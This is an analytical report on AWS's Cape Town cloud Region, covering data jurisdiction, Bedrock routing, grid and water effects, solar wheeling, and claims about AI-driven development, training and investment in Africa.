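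The CLOUD Act applies in much the same way whether AWS processes a claim in Cape Town or London, because Amazon controls the machines in both. Processing in London also brings in British law, since British authorities can demand data from computers on their territory. With global routing, the same is true of any country where Bedrock might process the claim. The practical risk is probably small, because AWS describes the processing as transient, so little should remain in the destination Region for anyone to demand later. Authorities are more likely to seek the claims and logs stored in Cape Town.

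AWS says it challenges demands it considers too broad and tells customers about them when the law allows. In 2025 it said that no demand since 2020, when it started reporting the figure, had led it to disclose to the American government any business or government content stored outside the United States. Such disclosures therefore seem rare, but this record does not limit what a court could order in future. Customers can encrypt stored files with keys that only they hold, so that AWS has nothing readable to hand over. They cannot protect a Bedrock request in the same way, because the model needs readable text.

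### Relying on a foreign provider

Bedrock's main attraction is that a small African company can use many of the same models as a bank in London or New York, paying for the tokens it uses without buying chips. AWS adds no surcharge for global routing, and some models cost less per token with global routing than with geographic routing.

Running a comparable model would cost most companies far more. At Spheron's price of $2.65 an hour for one H100, running eight continuously for a month costs about $15,500, or R265,000 at the spring 2026 exchange rate. That makes sense for a company that keeps the chips busy all day, but not for one that summarises a few hundred claims. Few African companies could afford security specialists, spare equipment and continuous monitoring on their own, whereas AWS can spread those costs over a very large number of customers.

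Customers depend on decisions that AWS and the model developers make abroad, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's hope that Africans will build and own their AI. AWS was promoting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to South African customers in January 2026 and plans to retire it less than 15 months later, in April 2027. Customers who built a program around it will have to switch to another model and test the program again. AWS also offers GPT-5.6 Sol through global routing to customers in Tel Aviv but not in Cape Town.

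Bedrock makes customers less dependent on any one model developer, since they can switch between five developers' models in Cape Town without leaving AWS. It does much less to reduce their dependence on AWS itself. A customer that wants the option to leave can keep copies of its data elsewhere and regularly test its program with a model from another provider. This takes time and money, and many small companies will reasonably decide it isn't worth doing.

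Outages are a more immediate risk. In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an AWS database service in northern Virginia disrupted many AWS services for most of a day. AWS argues that global routing makes AI services more resilient. This is a good argument for this kind of failure, because Bedrock may be able to use another destination Region if one has trouble.

Global routing cannot help if the source Region fails or the connections out of South Africa break. In March 2024, damage to several undersea cables off West Africa, including the West Africa Cable System, disrupted internet access in many African countries. If that happened again, the insurer's database in Cape Town could keep working for local users while its AI summaries slowed or stopped. AWS can send traffic along other cables, but the remaining cables may become congested when several fail at once. For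 work that cannot wait, the insurer could keep a small open-weight model on a G4dn server in Cape Town and accept worse summaries until the connection recovers.

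## Electricity and water use in Cape Town

When Bedrock sends a request from Cape Town to London, the British grid supplies the electricity to answer it. The Cape Town data centres use South African electricity mostly for ordinary servers and storage, and for the equipment that powers and cools them. AWS publishes how much electricity this supporting equipment uses relative to the computers, and how much water the data centres used in 2025. It does not appear to publish the Region's total electricity use, so the effect on the South African grid is hard to judge.

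### Two measures of efficiency

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use.

If a data centre's servers draw a constant 10 megawatts, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 1.9, its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 11.9 divided by 10, or 1.19. Over a year the servers use 87.6 million kilowatt-hours. If the site uses 10.5 million litres of water in that time, its water usage effectiveness (WUE) is 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour.

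AWS reports a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.19 for Cape Town in 2025 but leaves water usage effectiveness (WUE) blank for all three years in its fact sheet. It reports both measures for Melbourne, where its energy overhead is much lower, and for Singapore in its *Singapore Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026).

| Region | PUE 2023 | PUE 2024 | PUE 2025 | WUE 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.19 | not published |
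| Melbourne | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| Singapore | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.57 |

The improvement in Cape Town cut the overhead by about a fifth, but the total electricity for the same amount of computing by only 4%. Cape Town is still less efficient than AWS's data centres as a whole. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), those had a PUE of 1.15 in 2024, and the industry average was 1.25 in 2023.

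A Region's electricity use can rise even as its PUE falls. If AWS had 10 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.24 and then expanded to 20 megawatts at a PUE of 1.19, its total use would rise from 12.4 to 23.8 megawatts. PUE also doesn't measure how much work the computers do, so replacing old servers with more efficient ones can leave it unchanged.

### Water

AWS withdrew 9,506,756 litres of water in Cape Town in 2025, or about 26,000 litres a day. That is about 0.003% of the roughly 900 million litres the city uses each day. During the 2018 drought, Cape Town asked residents to use no more than 50 litres a day each. At that rate, AWS's 2025 withdrawal would supply about 520 people for a year.

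A yearly total does not show when AWS uses the water. Many data centres use outside air for cooling and evaporate water only in hot weather. Amazon says its Australian data centres draw no water on most days. If the Cape Town sites work the same way, they need most of their water in summer, when the city gets little rain and depends on reservoirs that filled in winter. Even if AWS had taken the whole year's water on just 60 hot days, it would have used less than 0.02% of the city's supply on each of them.

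The figure excludes the water that power stations use to generate AWS's electricity. South Africa gets most of its electricity from coal, and the power stations of Eskom, the state-owned utility, use roughly 1.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a data centre drawing an average of only 0.8 megawatts from the grid would indirectly use as much water as AWS withdrew in Cape Town. A Region with three Availability Zones almost certainly draws far more power. Most of this water comes from coal-mining areas in the north-east, so it does not reduce Cape Town's supply.

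AWS has promised to be "water positive" by 2030, which means returning more water to communities than it uses in its direct operations. It was 75% of the way there at the end of 2025. The promise covers AWS's operations worldwide but excludes the water used at power stations. AWS's South African fact sheet lists no project that returns water to Cape Town.

### Staying on during power cuts

A server loses the contents of its working memory if its power fails for even a moment, so data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators. The batteries take over immediately and run the servers until the generators start, and the generators then supply the site for as long as they have fuel. AECOM's *Thorney Lane Data Centre Emergency Back-Up Generation Facility BAT Assessment* (2026) covers emergency generators and their fuel storage for a proposed Amazon data centre west of London.

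Amazon wanted more electricity and water in Cape Town soon after the Region opened. In September 2020, it received conditional approval from the Western Cape Government to add diesel tanks and generators at one site, according to the government's *Application for Environmental Authorisation* (2020).

Generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour. The data centre in the earlier example, which draws 11.9 megawatts, would need about 6,000 litres to get through a two-hour power cut. During the worst periods of load shedding, when Eskom cut the power several times a day, running the generators would have been expensive and would have polluted the local air.

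Backup power at a data centre can keep a shop's AWS database running during a power cut, but the shop cannot reach it without power for its own router. A company with branches or customers in many places benefits more, because a power cut at its head office no longer stops the system for everyone else.

### The grid and electricity prices in 2026

Load shedding was much less of a problem by 2026. *Eskom continues sustained generation recovery* (2026), from the South African government news agency SAnews, reported that Eskom had not used it since 16 May 2025. By 30 November 2026, the country had gone more than 560 days without it, according to SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026).

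The main cause was that Eskom's power stations broke down less often. Unplanned outages fell from an average of 16,172 megawatts to 9,108 megawatts over three years. An average of 68% of Eskom's generating capacity was available in the financial year that began in April 2026, the highest share in six years. Eskom also spent R1.33 billion on diesel for its emergency turbines, down from R6.08 billion in the same part of the previous year.

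Eskom put its surplus capacity at about 6,600 megawatts in late November, up from just under 5,000 five weeks earlier. The surplus varies with demand and breakdowns, and nearly a third of Eskom's capacity was still unavailable on average. These are Eskom's own figures, but anyone in the country can confirm the absence of load shedding.

Eskom still makes another kind of planned cut, called load reduction, in high-risk neighbourhoods where illegal connections and meter tampering overload local equipment. SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026) reports that the number of affected customers has fallen from about 1.69 million to 102,551. Eskom plans to end the practice by March 2027. Because these cuts are local, they are unlikely to affect a large data centre directly.

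Electricity has become more reliable but more expensive. Eskom's prices rose by an average of 8.76% on 1 April 2026 for customers it supplies directly, and by 9.01% on 1 July for municipalities, which resell the power. Eskom (2026) announced both increases in March. The energy regulator, Nersa, first approved increases of 5.36% for 2026 and 6.19% for 2027, but raised them to 8.76% and 8.83% after admitting errors in its calculations, according to Reuters' *Nersa says Eskom can increase charges more than previously approved* (2026). Over the two years, prices for direct customers will rise by 18.4% instead of 11.9%.

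These increases affect the R30.4 billion plan because it includes AWS's electricity bills. If AWS paid R200 million a year for electricity before the two increases, the same amount of electricity would cost about R237 million after them. Its reported investment would rise by about R37 million a year even if it added no servers.

### What the first solar plant can power

Amazon buys solar power in South Africa through wheeling, in which a private power station feeds electricity into Eskom's grid and a customer elsewhere takes the same amount out. TechCentral reported in December 2020 that a planned solar plant in the Northern Cape would supply Amazon's sites, including the Cape Town data centres, this way. The SOLA Group, a South African solar company, built the plant, which opened in late 2021.

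The plant has a capacity of 10 megawatts, but it reaches that only in strong sunlight. AWS expects it to generate up to 28,000 megawatt-hours a year, an average of 3.2 megawatts. At Cape Town's PUE of 1.19, that is enough for about 2.7 megawatts of computers, with the remaining 0.5 megawatts going to cooling and other overheads. If each server drew 500 watts, the plant could power about 5,400 of them.

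Energize, a South African trade publication, describes wheeling as a financial transaction. The data centres receive the same mix of coal, nuclear, solar and other power as their neighbours, because no cable connects them directly to the solar panels. The solar plant therefore cannot keep AWS's servers running when the local grid fails.

### Later solar and wind projects

Amazon's second project, the 195-megawatt Springbok solar plant in the Free State, is much larger, but Amazon shares it with other buyers, including the mobile operator Vodacom, the insurer Old Mutual and the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater. The plant began commercial operation in October 2025. Moyo (2025), in *Amazon anchors SA’s first multi-buyer solar wheeling project*, reports that Amazon's long-term commitment as anchor buyer helped SOLA finance the plant.

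MyBroadband's *Amazon helps with electricity prices in South Africa* (2026) estimates that Amazon uses 28 megawatts of capacity from the two plants combined. That leaves about 18 megawatts from Springbok, or 9% of the plant's capacity. This is a surprisingly small share for an anchor buyer, so the estimate may be too low, or the length of Amazon's contract may have mattered more than its size.

Springbok can generate about 430,000 megawatt-hours a year. Amazon's 9% would come to nearly 40,000, and the two plants together would supply the company with just under 68,000. That is an average of 7.7 megawatts, enough to run about 6.5 megawatts of computers.

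It is unclear whether Amazon has any wind power in South Africa. In the fact sheet, AWS says Amazon has invested in "solar and wind projects in South Africa as part of 40+ projects" in countries that rely heavily on fossil fuels. Cape Business News' *Amazon is the largest corporate purchaser of renewable energy globally* lists Australia, China, India and Poland among the countries with these projects, and the only South African project it names is the first solar plant. MyBroadband reports two projects in South Africa, both solar. The phrase "solar and wind" may therefore describe the whole group of 40+ projects rather than the South African ones alone.

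### Yearly matching and hourly supply

Amazon set a goal of running on 100% renewable energy by 2030 and says it met it in 2023. According to Data Centre Magazine, Amazon "matched" all the electricity its global operations used with renewable energy. ITWeb Africa's *AWS to invest over a billion dollars to boost cloud, AI* (2024) described the target as "powering" all of AWS's infrastructure with renewable energy, which readers could easily take to mean the data centres no longer use power from coal.

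Suppose a data centre draws a constant 3.2 megawatts, the average output of the first solar plant. On a typical day, the data centre uses 76.8 megawatt-hours and the plant generates the same amount. But if the plant generates all of this in ten hours of daylight, the data centre can use only 32 megawatt-hours of it as it is generated, and the other 44.8 go to other customers on the grid. During the remaining 14 hours, the data centre takes 44.8 megawatt-hours from the grid, mostly from coal. The owner can claim a 100% match over the year, although solar power covered the data centre's use in only 42% of hours.

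Matching electricity use with solar power over a year still reduces emissions. AWS estimates that the first plant avoids 25,000 tons of carbon emissions a year, or about 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour, which is close to what a coal-fired power station emits. As long as solar power replaces coal during the day, the reduction roughly equals the emissions from the coal power the data centre uses at night. This is a reasonable argument for building solar plants in South Africa rather than a country with cleaner electricity. The argument will weaken as South Africa adds more solar power, because another plant will then replace less coal at midday.

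Batteries can narrow the gap by storing solar power for the evening. In April 2026, Amazon signed nine renewable energy contracts in Australia, eight of which combine solar panels with batteries. Neither of Amazon's South African plants appears to have batteries.

Amazon's claim also covers its operations worldwide, so South African projects may not match the Cape Town Region's electricity use. Extra wind power in the United States could make up for a shortfall in South Africa.

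### What the missing total would show

AWS must know how much electricity its Cape Town computers use, because it needs that number to calculate the PUE. If it also published the WUE, anyone could estimate the electricity by dividing the litres of water by the WUE. Without the WUE, the water figure is almost useless for estimating electricity. At AWS's global WUE of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, the water withdrawn in Cape Town would mean the computers draw about 9 megawatts on average. At Melbourne's WUE they would draw 18 megawatts, and at Singapore's, 0.7.

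The table shows how much the missing number matters. It assumes that Amazon receives an average of 7.7 megawatts from the two solar plants and uses all of it for the Region.

| If the Region's average use is | Share matched by the two solar plants | Share of Eskom's November surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 77% | 0.2% |
| 50 MW | 15% | 0.8% |
| 100 MW | 8% | 1.5% |

In all three cases, the Region would be a small load for the national grid, and it is unlikely to cause load shedding while Eskom has a surplus this large. The solar contracts could cover most of the Region's electricity use or very little of it. MyBroadband suggests that Amazon's spending on power generation helps limit price increases for everyone else, but that would depend on whether the new plants supply more electricity than AWS's data centres use, which nobody outside the company can check.

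The effect on other customers also depends on what the data centres replace. A study AWS published with the consultancy Accenture estimates that AWS infrastructure is up to 4.1 times as efficient as companies' own server rooms. If a Cape Town company closes an inefficient server room and moves to AWS, the country may use less electricity even though the Region uses more. The 4.1 figure is a maximum for well-optimised systems, and new uses of computing would still add to demand.

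A national electricity surplus does not guarantee that the cables and substations serving a particular suburb have enough capacity. Cape Town's planning tribunal approved a 174-megavolt-ampere data centre for another American company, Equinix, despite a lack of information about its effect on local water and electricity supplies, according to Foxglove's *US data centre gets approval in South Africa*. Foxglove, a British campaign group, had objected to the plan with Housing Assembly, a Western Cape housing movement. In August 2026 the two groups and Open Secrets, a Cape Town non-profit, made a joint submission on data centres to the South African Human Rights Commission (Foxglove, 2026).

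AWS's electricity demand in Cape Town could grow quickly if it installed modern AI chips there. Customers could then keep their AI requests in South Africa, but the electricity would come from a grid that still depends on coal. Britain, where some of those requests may go now, closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

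## Training, customers and the argument that Africa can skip stages

AWS can keep its Cape Town servers running through a power cut, but many of the people it hopes to reach have no reliable electricity. This matters for Ball's argument, made at the Johannesburg summit in August 2026, that Africa can adopt AI without going through the older stages of computing, just as it adopted mobile phones without first laying telephone lines to every home.

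### Ball's argument

Patel (2026), in *Africa's tech leapfrog*, described a path from mobile phones to banking to AI. Gibson and Malinga reported the steps in more detail:

1. In 1990 South Africa had 4 million phone connections for 40 million people. It now has more than two per person, because people took up mobile phones instead of waiting for copper lines.
2. Africans began to pay each other by phone before conventional banking had become widespread. Africa now has more mobile money transactions than anywhere else.
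3. Organisations used to adopt new technology in stages, so those furthest ahead kept their advantage. With cloud computing and AI, newcomers can overtake them.
4. Africans can therefore build and own AI products as well as use them.

The phone figures count connections, and many people have more than one SIM card. Malinga cites more than 100 million mobile connections, while two connections for each of South Africa's roughly 63 million people would make 126 million. Phones spread very quickly on either figure.

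### What phones and mobile money replaced

Mobile networks avoid one of the most expensive parts of a telephone system, the separate wire to each home. One mast can serve thousands of people. *Unlocking the Potential*, a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), points to these lower fixed costs. A mast still needs electricity and a high-capacity link to the rest of the network. Skipping landlines also had a drawback, because fixed broadband usually carries more data, with less delay and fewer interruptions.

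Mobile money works through shopkeepers who act as agents. A customer hands cash to an agent, and the phone company credits her account. She can then send money with a basic phone, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. The system doesn't need bank branches, but it still depends on ordinary banks to hold the money that matches customers' balances.

Mobile money services began in the Philippines several years before Africa had them, though Gibson's report credits Africa with the world's first system. They grew far larger in Africa, which had about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered accounts at the end of 2024, according to Schindler and colleagues. One person can hold several accounts and leave some unused. Kenya's M-Pesa, which opened in 2007, has 60 million customers in eight countries, according to BCG's *Advancing Africa's Digital and AI Future Through Investment*.

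Ball's history is therefore mostly right. In both cases, a cheaper technology took the place of missing infrastructure and worked on devices people could afford. The comparison with AI holds only if AI can do the same.

### What AI needs

A new company can skip buying its own servers by renting computing, but it and its customers still need electricity and internet access. ISS African Futures' *Leapfrogging* lists transport and reliable electricity among Africa's largest infrastructure deficits.

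About 670 million people worldwide have no electricity, and 85% of them, or roughly 570 million, live in sub-Saharan Africa. Some 35 million people in the region gain access each year, but population growth reduces the net gain to 5 million. At that pace, connecting everyone would take more than a century.

The table gives other figures that Schindler and colleagues collected. Some cover the whole continent and others only sub-Saharan Africa.

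| Measure | Africa or sub-Saharan Africa | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 38% | 68% worldwide |
| Mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 52 | 95 worldwide |
| Smartphones as a share of mobile connections | 55% | about 80% in East Asia and the Pacific |
| Firms' average losses from power cuts | 8.4% of yearly sales | 5.2% worldwide |
| Enrolment in higher education | 9% | about 40% worldwide |

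Mobile networks cover 86% of the population, but many people within reach of a signal still do not go online, some because data and smartphones cost too much. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

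Language is another obstacle. AI models learn from very large amounts of text, and many African languages have little text in digital form. Masakhane, a volunteer network of more than 1,000 people in 30 countries, builds open collections of text and tools for these languages.

Cloud computing can help more directly with developers' shortage of computing power. Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the powerful machines their research needs. A specialist in a rich country can test a change to a model every 30 minutes, while an African counterpart may wait up to six days for one result. A developer in Nairobi who can pay in dollars can rent the same chips from AWS as a developer in London.

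Ball's comparison is strongest for AI that works on basic phones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls such cheap tools "small AI" and recommends delivering advice by text message or voice call where power and internet access are poor. A farmer can get this advice without a computer because the model runs elsewhere. The AI partly replaces the scarce experts who would otherwise have visited the farm.

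Some evidence suggests that this works. Touza and colleagues, cited by Schindler and colleagues, found that farmers who received AI advice by text message had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher farm incomes than a matched group. The study covered only one season, and matching cannot rule out that the farmers who signed up were more ambitious. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya, Korom and colleagues recorded 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI support. De Simone and colleagues found that six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot in Nigerian secondary schools raised learning by the equivalent of about two years of school. This very large effect partly reflects how little pupils normally learn in a year.

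These services need a phone signal, local knowledge and a little computing. They do not show that African companies can generally overtake richer competitors. In Microsoft's data, which are based largely on Windows computers, AI use was below 10% in sub-Saharan Africa and two to three times as high in Europe and the Americas.

### When the machines belong to foreign companies

Whitehead wrote in a headline that the analogy with mobile phones "has a gap". One clear difference is that a phone company has to put up masts in the country it serves and get a licence from the government, while an AI company can serve the same country from abroad, as AWS does when it sends requests from Cape Town to other Regions. An African government then has less control over the service and less to tax.

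Schindler and colleagues warn that countries which rely on foreign providers may have little bargaining power over prices, data and technical standards, and could lose service during a political conflict. BCG, a consultancy, goes further and argues that countries must produce AI technology, not only consume more of it.

M-Pesa's history weakens this objection. The British company Vodafone developed the service, whose main servers were in Germany until they moved to Kenya in 2015. Kenyans benefited from cheap, safe payments for years before the move.

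Suppose a Kenyan retailer pays $1,000 a month for a foreign AI service that saves it $4,000 of work. All of the $1,000 may leave the country, but the retailer still gains $3,000. If the provider later raises the price to $3,000, the gain falls to $1,000. This risk is smaller if the retailer can easily switch to another provider.

The World Bank warns that a small number of companies control the best models, the chips and the data centres, but notes that other countries can adapt those models without spending billions of dollars to build their own. It recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to build the most advanced models. On this view, most African countries have little reason to delay using AI until they own the chips and data centres.

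Ball's hope that Africans will be "building AI and owning AI" can mean several things. A company that rents everything from AWS can still own its program, its data and its relationship with customers. It does not own the chips, or the model if it uses one from Anthropic or OpenAI. Renting computing makes it much easier to own the first three, but does little to help a company own models or chips.

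### The $16.5 billion market

Ball said that Africa's AI market would reach $16.5 billion by 2030, growing by 27% a year. Malinga attributes the forecast to the payments company Mastercard. Mastercard's *AI in Africa to top $16.5B by 2030* (2025) credits the market data company Statista, and BusinessTech links the figure to Statista's outlook for the African AI market.

Mastercard values the market at $4.5 billion in 2025. Growing to $16.5 billion in five years requires about 30% a year. At 27%, the market would reach only $14.9 billion. The 27% figure may come from a different part of Mastercard's report, as ThisDay's *Mastercard* (2025) gives a growth rate of 27.08% a year for Nigeria alone.

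The starting value is also an estimate, since Mastercard published it in August 2025, before the year ended. A chart of the African AI market in Brookings' *Foresight Africa 2025-2030* (2025) labels the figures for 2022 and 2023 as actual and those from 2024 onward as forecasts.

Market size normally means how much customers spend, which is a poor measure of how much Africa gains. If a Nigerian bank pays an American company $1 million for AI, the Nigerian market grows by $1 million even if all the money goes abroad. If the bank saves $5 million as a result, the market figure doesn't include the saving. The forecast is therefore more useful to a company deciding whether to sell AI in Africa than to a government deciding whether to support it.

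### The four percentage points of GDP

Ball also said that AI could add four percentage points to Africa's GDP if the right foundations were in place. Malinga attributes the figure to the IMF, while Gibson attributes it to the World Economic Forum. Malinga is almost certainly right, because the figure and the condition both match an article by three IMF economists that ITWeb links to. IPS reprinted the article as *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026).

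The estimate comes from the paper by Schindler and colleagues and covers only sub-Saharan Africa. In the scenario Ball cited, the region's GDP is about 4% higher after ten years than it would be without AI, which is nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Someone who heard "four percentage points" could easily think it meant four points of extra growth every year.

The economists multiplied four numbers for each sector of the economy and added up the results:

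productivity gain = Σ (sector weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

- The sector weight is the sector's total output divided by the country's GDP.
- Exposure is the share of the work that AI can affect.
- Adoption is the share of firms or workers that use AI.
- The saving is how much AI cuts the cost of the work it affects.

For example, suppose a sector's output equals half of GDP, AI can affect 20% of its work, 10% of its firms use AI, and those firms save 30% on the affected work. The sector's contribution is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If 40% of firms used AI, the contribution would be 1.2%.

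The economists then assumed that higher productivity would attract more investment, so they divided the productivity gain by one minus the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. If that share is about half, the effect on GDP is about twice the effect on productivity.

Under current conditions, productivity rises by only 0.2% over ten years and GDP by 0.4%. The IMF article gives 0.2% for GDP, apparently using the figure for productivity. The 4% scenario adds several improvements:

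| Part of the scenario | Percentage points of GDP after ten years |
|---|---|
| Productivity gain under current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI affects more kinds of work | 0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 |
| Higher productivity in farming | 0.8 |
| Extra investment | 1.9 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Faster adoption means a rise from below 10% to about 40%. The economists stress that this depends on better electricity, internet access and skills. Goko, who covered the paper for Reuters, wrote that the gain could be negligible without such reforms. AWS's data centres could help with adoption, but they do not bring power to villages or make phones cheaper.

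Much of the 4% also depends on farming, which employs roughly half of the region's workers. South Africa would probably gain less there, because farming makes up less than 5% of its economy. But it has the largest estimated productivity gain under current conditions, about 0.4%, because more of its people do work that AI can already affect.

The estimate could be too low. The economists assumed that AI saves about 30% on the tasks it affects, but newer research has found gains of almost 60% for programmers. They also left out new inventions that AI might make possible. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Using the same general method for the United States, Acemoglu found gains of 0.7% in ten years, while Aghion and Bunel found gains of up to 6%.

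The estimate could also be too high. In separate work, one of the economists found that changes elsewhere in the economy, such as workers moving between industries, would reduce growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The paper calls this limited, but it would remove about a quarter of the gain in the 4% scenario.

Other forecasts are larger. The African Development Bank estimates that AI could add $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, nearly a third of its current yearly output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). McKinsey's *Leading, not lagging* puts the possible value of generative AI, which produces text and images, at up to $100 billion a year. That is about 3% of Africa's output, though McKinsey counts "economic value", which is not the same as GDP. All of these forecasts depend on governments and companies making the necessary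 changes, and none estimates the effect of AWS's spending.

### One million people trained

AWS says it has trained more than one million Africans in cloud and AI skills. In its fact sheet, AWS says it has provided "free and paid training" to more than 350,000 people in South Africa since 2017. Tredger reported in August 2025 that AWS's centre in Cape Town had trained over 51,000 people. These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together.

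AWS does not define training in the fact sheet. Someone who took a one-hour online course and someone who studied full-time for several months could each count as one person trained. It is also unclear whether a person who takes three courses counts once or three times.

The Cape Town figure suggests that many of the courses are short. Ball said the centre was three years old in August 2025, although the provincial government had welcomed its opening only two years earlier. At 250 working days a year, 51,000 people is about 70 a day over three years or 100 a day over two. One centre could teach that many people in brief sessions, but probably not in months-long courses. AWS may also be counting online classes and events held elsewhere.

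Short courses can still be useful because they cost little and help people find out whether they want to learn more. AWS also runs longer programmes, such as re/Start, which prepares people for their first jobs in cloud computing, but a single total does not separate these from the short courses.

The published totals also don't show how many people passed an exam or found work. To learn whether the training helped people get jobs, AWS would need to follow both trainees and similar people without the training, and there is no sign in its summit speeches or fact sheet that it does. If 60 out of 100 trainees had jobs a year later, and 50 out of 100 in the other group did, the course would have helped about ten trainees.

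AWS benefits from the training because people who learn its products are more likely to use them at work. Many of the basic ideas also apply to Microsoft's and Google's services. But people with new skills also need employers. Schindler and colleagues expect up to 15 million people to enter sub-Saharan Africa's workforce each year by 2030, and they warn that AI specialists already leave for countries with better access to computing power.

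### The programme for black-owned firms

AWS's programme for small black-owned technology businesses has a legal purpose as well as a social one. South Africa's empowerment law, known as B-BBEE, aims to give black South Africans a larger share of the economy after apartheid. Companies receive scores for black ownership, management, training and support for suppliers, among other things. A good score helps a company win government contracts and also private customers, whose own scores depend partly on their suppliers' scores.

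A South African company can raise its ownership score by selling shares to black investors. This is harder for multinationals that own their subsidiaries outright, so the rules let these multinationals earn ownership points by paying for a government-approved "equity equivalent investment programme". They must generally contribute either 25% of the value of their South African operations, or 4% of their annual South African revenue for as long as the programme runs. Under the revenue option, a company with R1 billion in local sales would spend R40 million a year.

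AWS planned to invest R365 million by December 2026. It has supported 47 firms since 2020, according to ITWeb's *How AWS is helping to build SA's next generation of cloud entrepreneurs* (2026), which accompanies a video series that AWS sponsors. If AWS spent the full amount on these firms, that would average about R7.8 million each. The firms receive technical training, business coaching and help finding customers, and join AWS's network of partners.

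If Amazon had sold shares in its South African company to Black investors, they would have received part of its profits and perhaps a say in how it was run. The 47 firms in the programme receive neither, but their owners keep whatever they build. The programme also reaches people who are starting businesses, whereas share sales can benefit a few investors who are already wealthy.

AWS also gains, because its partners sell and install its services. It therefore has a good reason to help them succeed, but they may become dependent on one supplier.

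According to research quoted by ITWeb, up to 80% of small and medium-sized South African businesses fail within five years. This would be a useful benchmark if AWS published how many of the 47 firms are still trading and how many people they employ. The comparison would still make the programme look somewhat better than it is, because AWS presumably chose promising firms.

### Aerobotics and other customers

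Ball's best example of an African company that builds its own AI is Aerobotics, from Cape Town. It combines pictures from drones, satellites and phones to monitor the health of 65 million trees. It uses Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for training and running AI models. A farmer with thousands of trees can use the results to decide which ones to inspect, instead of walking every row.

Ball said Aerobotics had used AWS's worldwide network to expand into 18 countries, including the United States. This supports her claim that a company can sell abroad without first building data centres there. Aerobotics also owns its product, so it is a good example of what she meant by Africans "owning AI".

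Aerobotics is weaker evidence for the spending in Cape Town. The company started in 2014, six years before the Region opened, so it cannot have depended on local AWS servers at first. Analysing pictures of trees rarely requires an answer within milliseconds, and the company could process many of them in another country. The older AI chips in Cape Town are suitable for image recognition, so some of this work could run there, but Ball gave no details.

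The number of trees measures how widely farmers use the product, not how much it helps them. Schindler and colleagues cite a 15% gain in yields and a 15% reduction in pesticides for Aerobotics, but they take these figures from another publication and do not describe a comparison group. The benefits may also go mainly to commercial orchards. Most African farmers have small plots, and advice by text message is likely to suit them better than drones.

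Ball's other examples are harder to check because the reports do not name the companies. A South African financial technology firm uses AI to verify the identities of customers in informal retail, such as small township shops. This can make it worthwhile to serve people whose accounts would otherwise cost too much to check. An East African insurer used an AI agent to take a product from an idea to a working service in 20 days, but a quick launch does not show that customers bought the insurance or that the insurer paid their claims.

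In Nigeria, the education company FlexiSAF launched a study app in April 2024 with support from AWS. The app has 130,000 learners at 260 universities, according to TechCabal's *AWS and FlexiSAF transforming education in Nigeria with AI Instructor Initiative* (2026), an article supplied by a commercial partner. This figure counts only users, whereas De Simone and colleagues' study of chatbot tutoring measured what students learned.

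The examples show that some African businesses already sell useful AI products using rented computing. But companies choose their most successful customers for speeches, so the examples don't show how many others tried and failed. Nor do they show whether the successful businesses would have done as well with another provider.

### The engineering unit and the health credits

AWS is addressing the skills shortage through both its courses and a new $1 billion engineering unit. The unit's thousands of engineers will use AI agents to help write customers' software and will check the results themselves. Malinga reported that the unit aims to cut the time needed to deploy an AI system from months to days and to leave customers able to run it on their own.

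This could help an African bank that has tested AI but cannot hire enough people to put it into daily use. It is less likely to help the newcomers in Ball's argument. AWS expects its main customers to include regulated industries, financial companies and government agencies, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The first named customers are mostly American, including Southwest Airlines and the National Football League, and none is African.

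The $100 million in health credits is for non-profits, government agencies and research institutions. Credits can let a clinic or laboratory try AI without paying, but it will need other funding to continue after the credits run out. Neither the credits nor the engineering unit is part of the $1.5 billion, which AWS assigns to the Cape Town Region.

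## How the commitment compares with other spending on data centres

AWS's $1.5 billion commitment averages about $214 million a year over the seven years from 2023 to 2029. Few technology projects in South Africa are larger, but Amazon spends $214 million on capital projects in less than nine hours.

### Amazon's total spending

In its annual results, Amazon (2026) reported $128.3 billion of capital spending in 2025, after subtracting incentives and the proceeds of equipment it sold. In February 2026 it expected to spend about $200 billion that year. It raised its forecast to $220 billion in July, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated that figure in October, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of the money is for AI data centres, but the total also includes robots and satellites.

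Amazon's *Segment Information*, part of its 2025 accounts, shows how much property and equipment AWS alone added.

| Spending worldwide | Amount | Cape Town's $214 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's capital spending, 2025 | $128.3bn | 0.17% |
| Amazon's expected capital spending, 2026 | $220bn | 0.10% |
| AWS's new property and equipment, 2023 | $24.8bn | 0.86% |
| AWS's new property and equipment, 2025 | $96.5bn | 0.22% |

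These shares overstate Cape Town's portion of the worldwide spending, because the $214 million includes running costs and the worldwide figures do not. If running costs are half of the South African total, Cape Town's share of AWS's new property and equipment in 2025 was only 0.11%.

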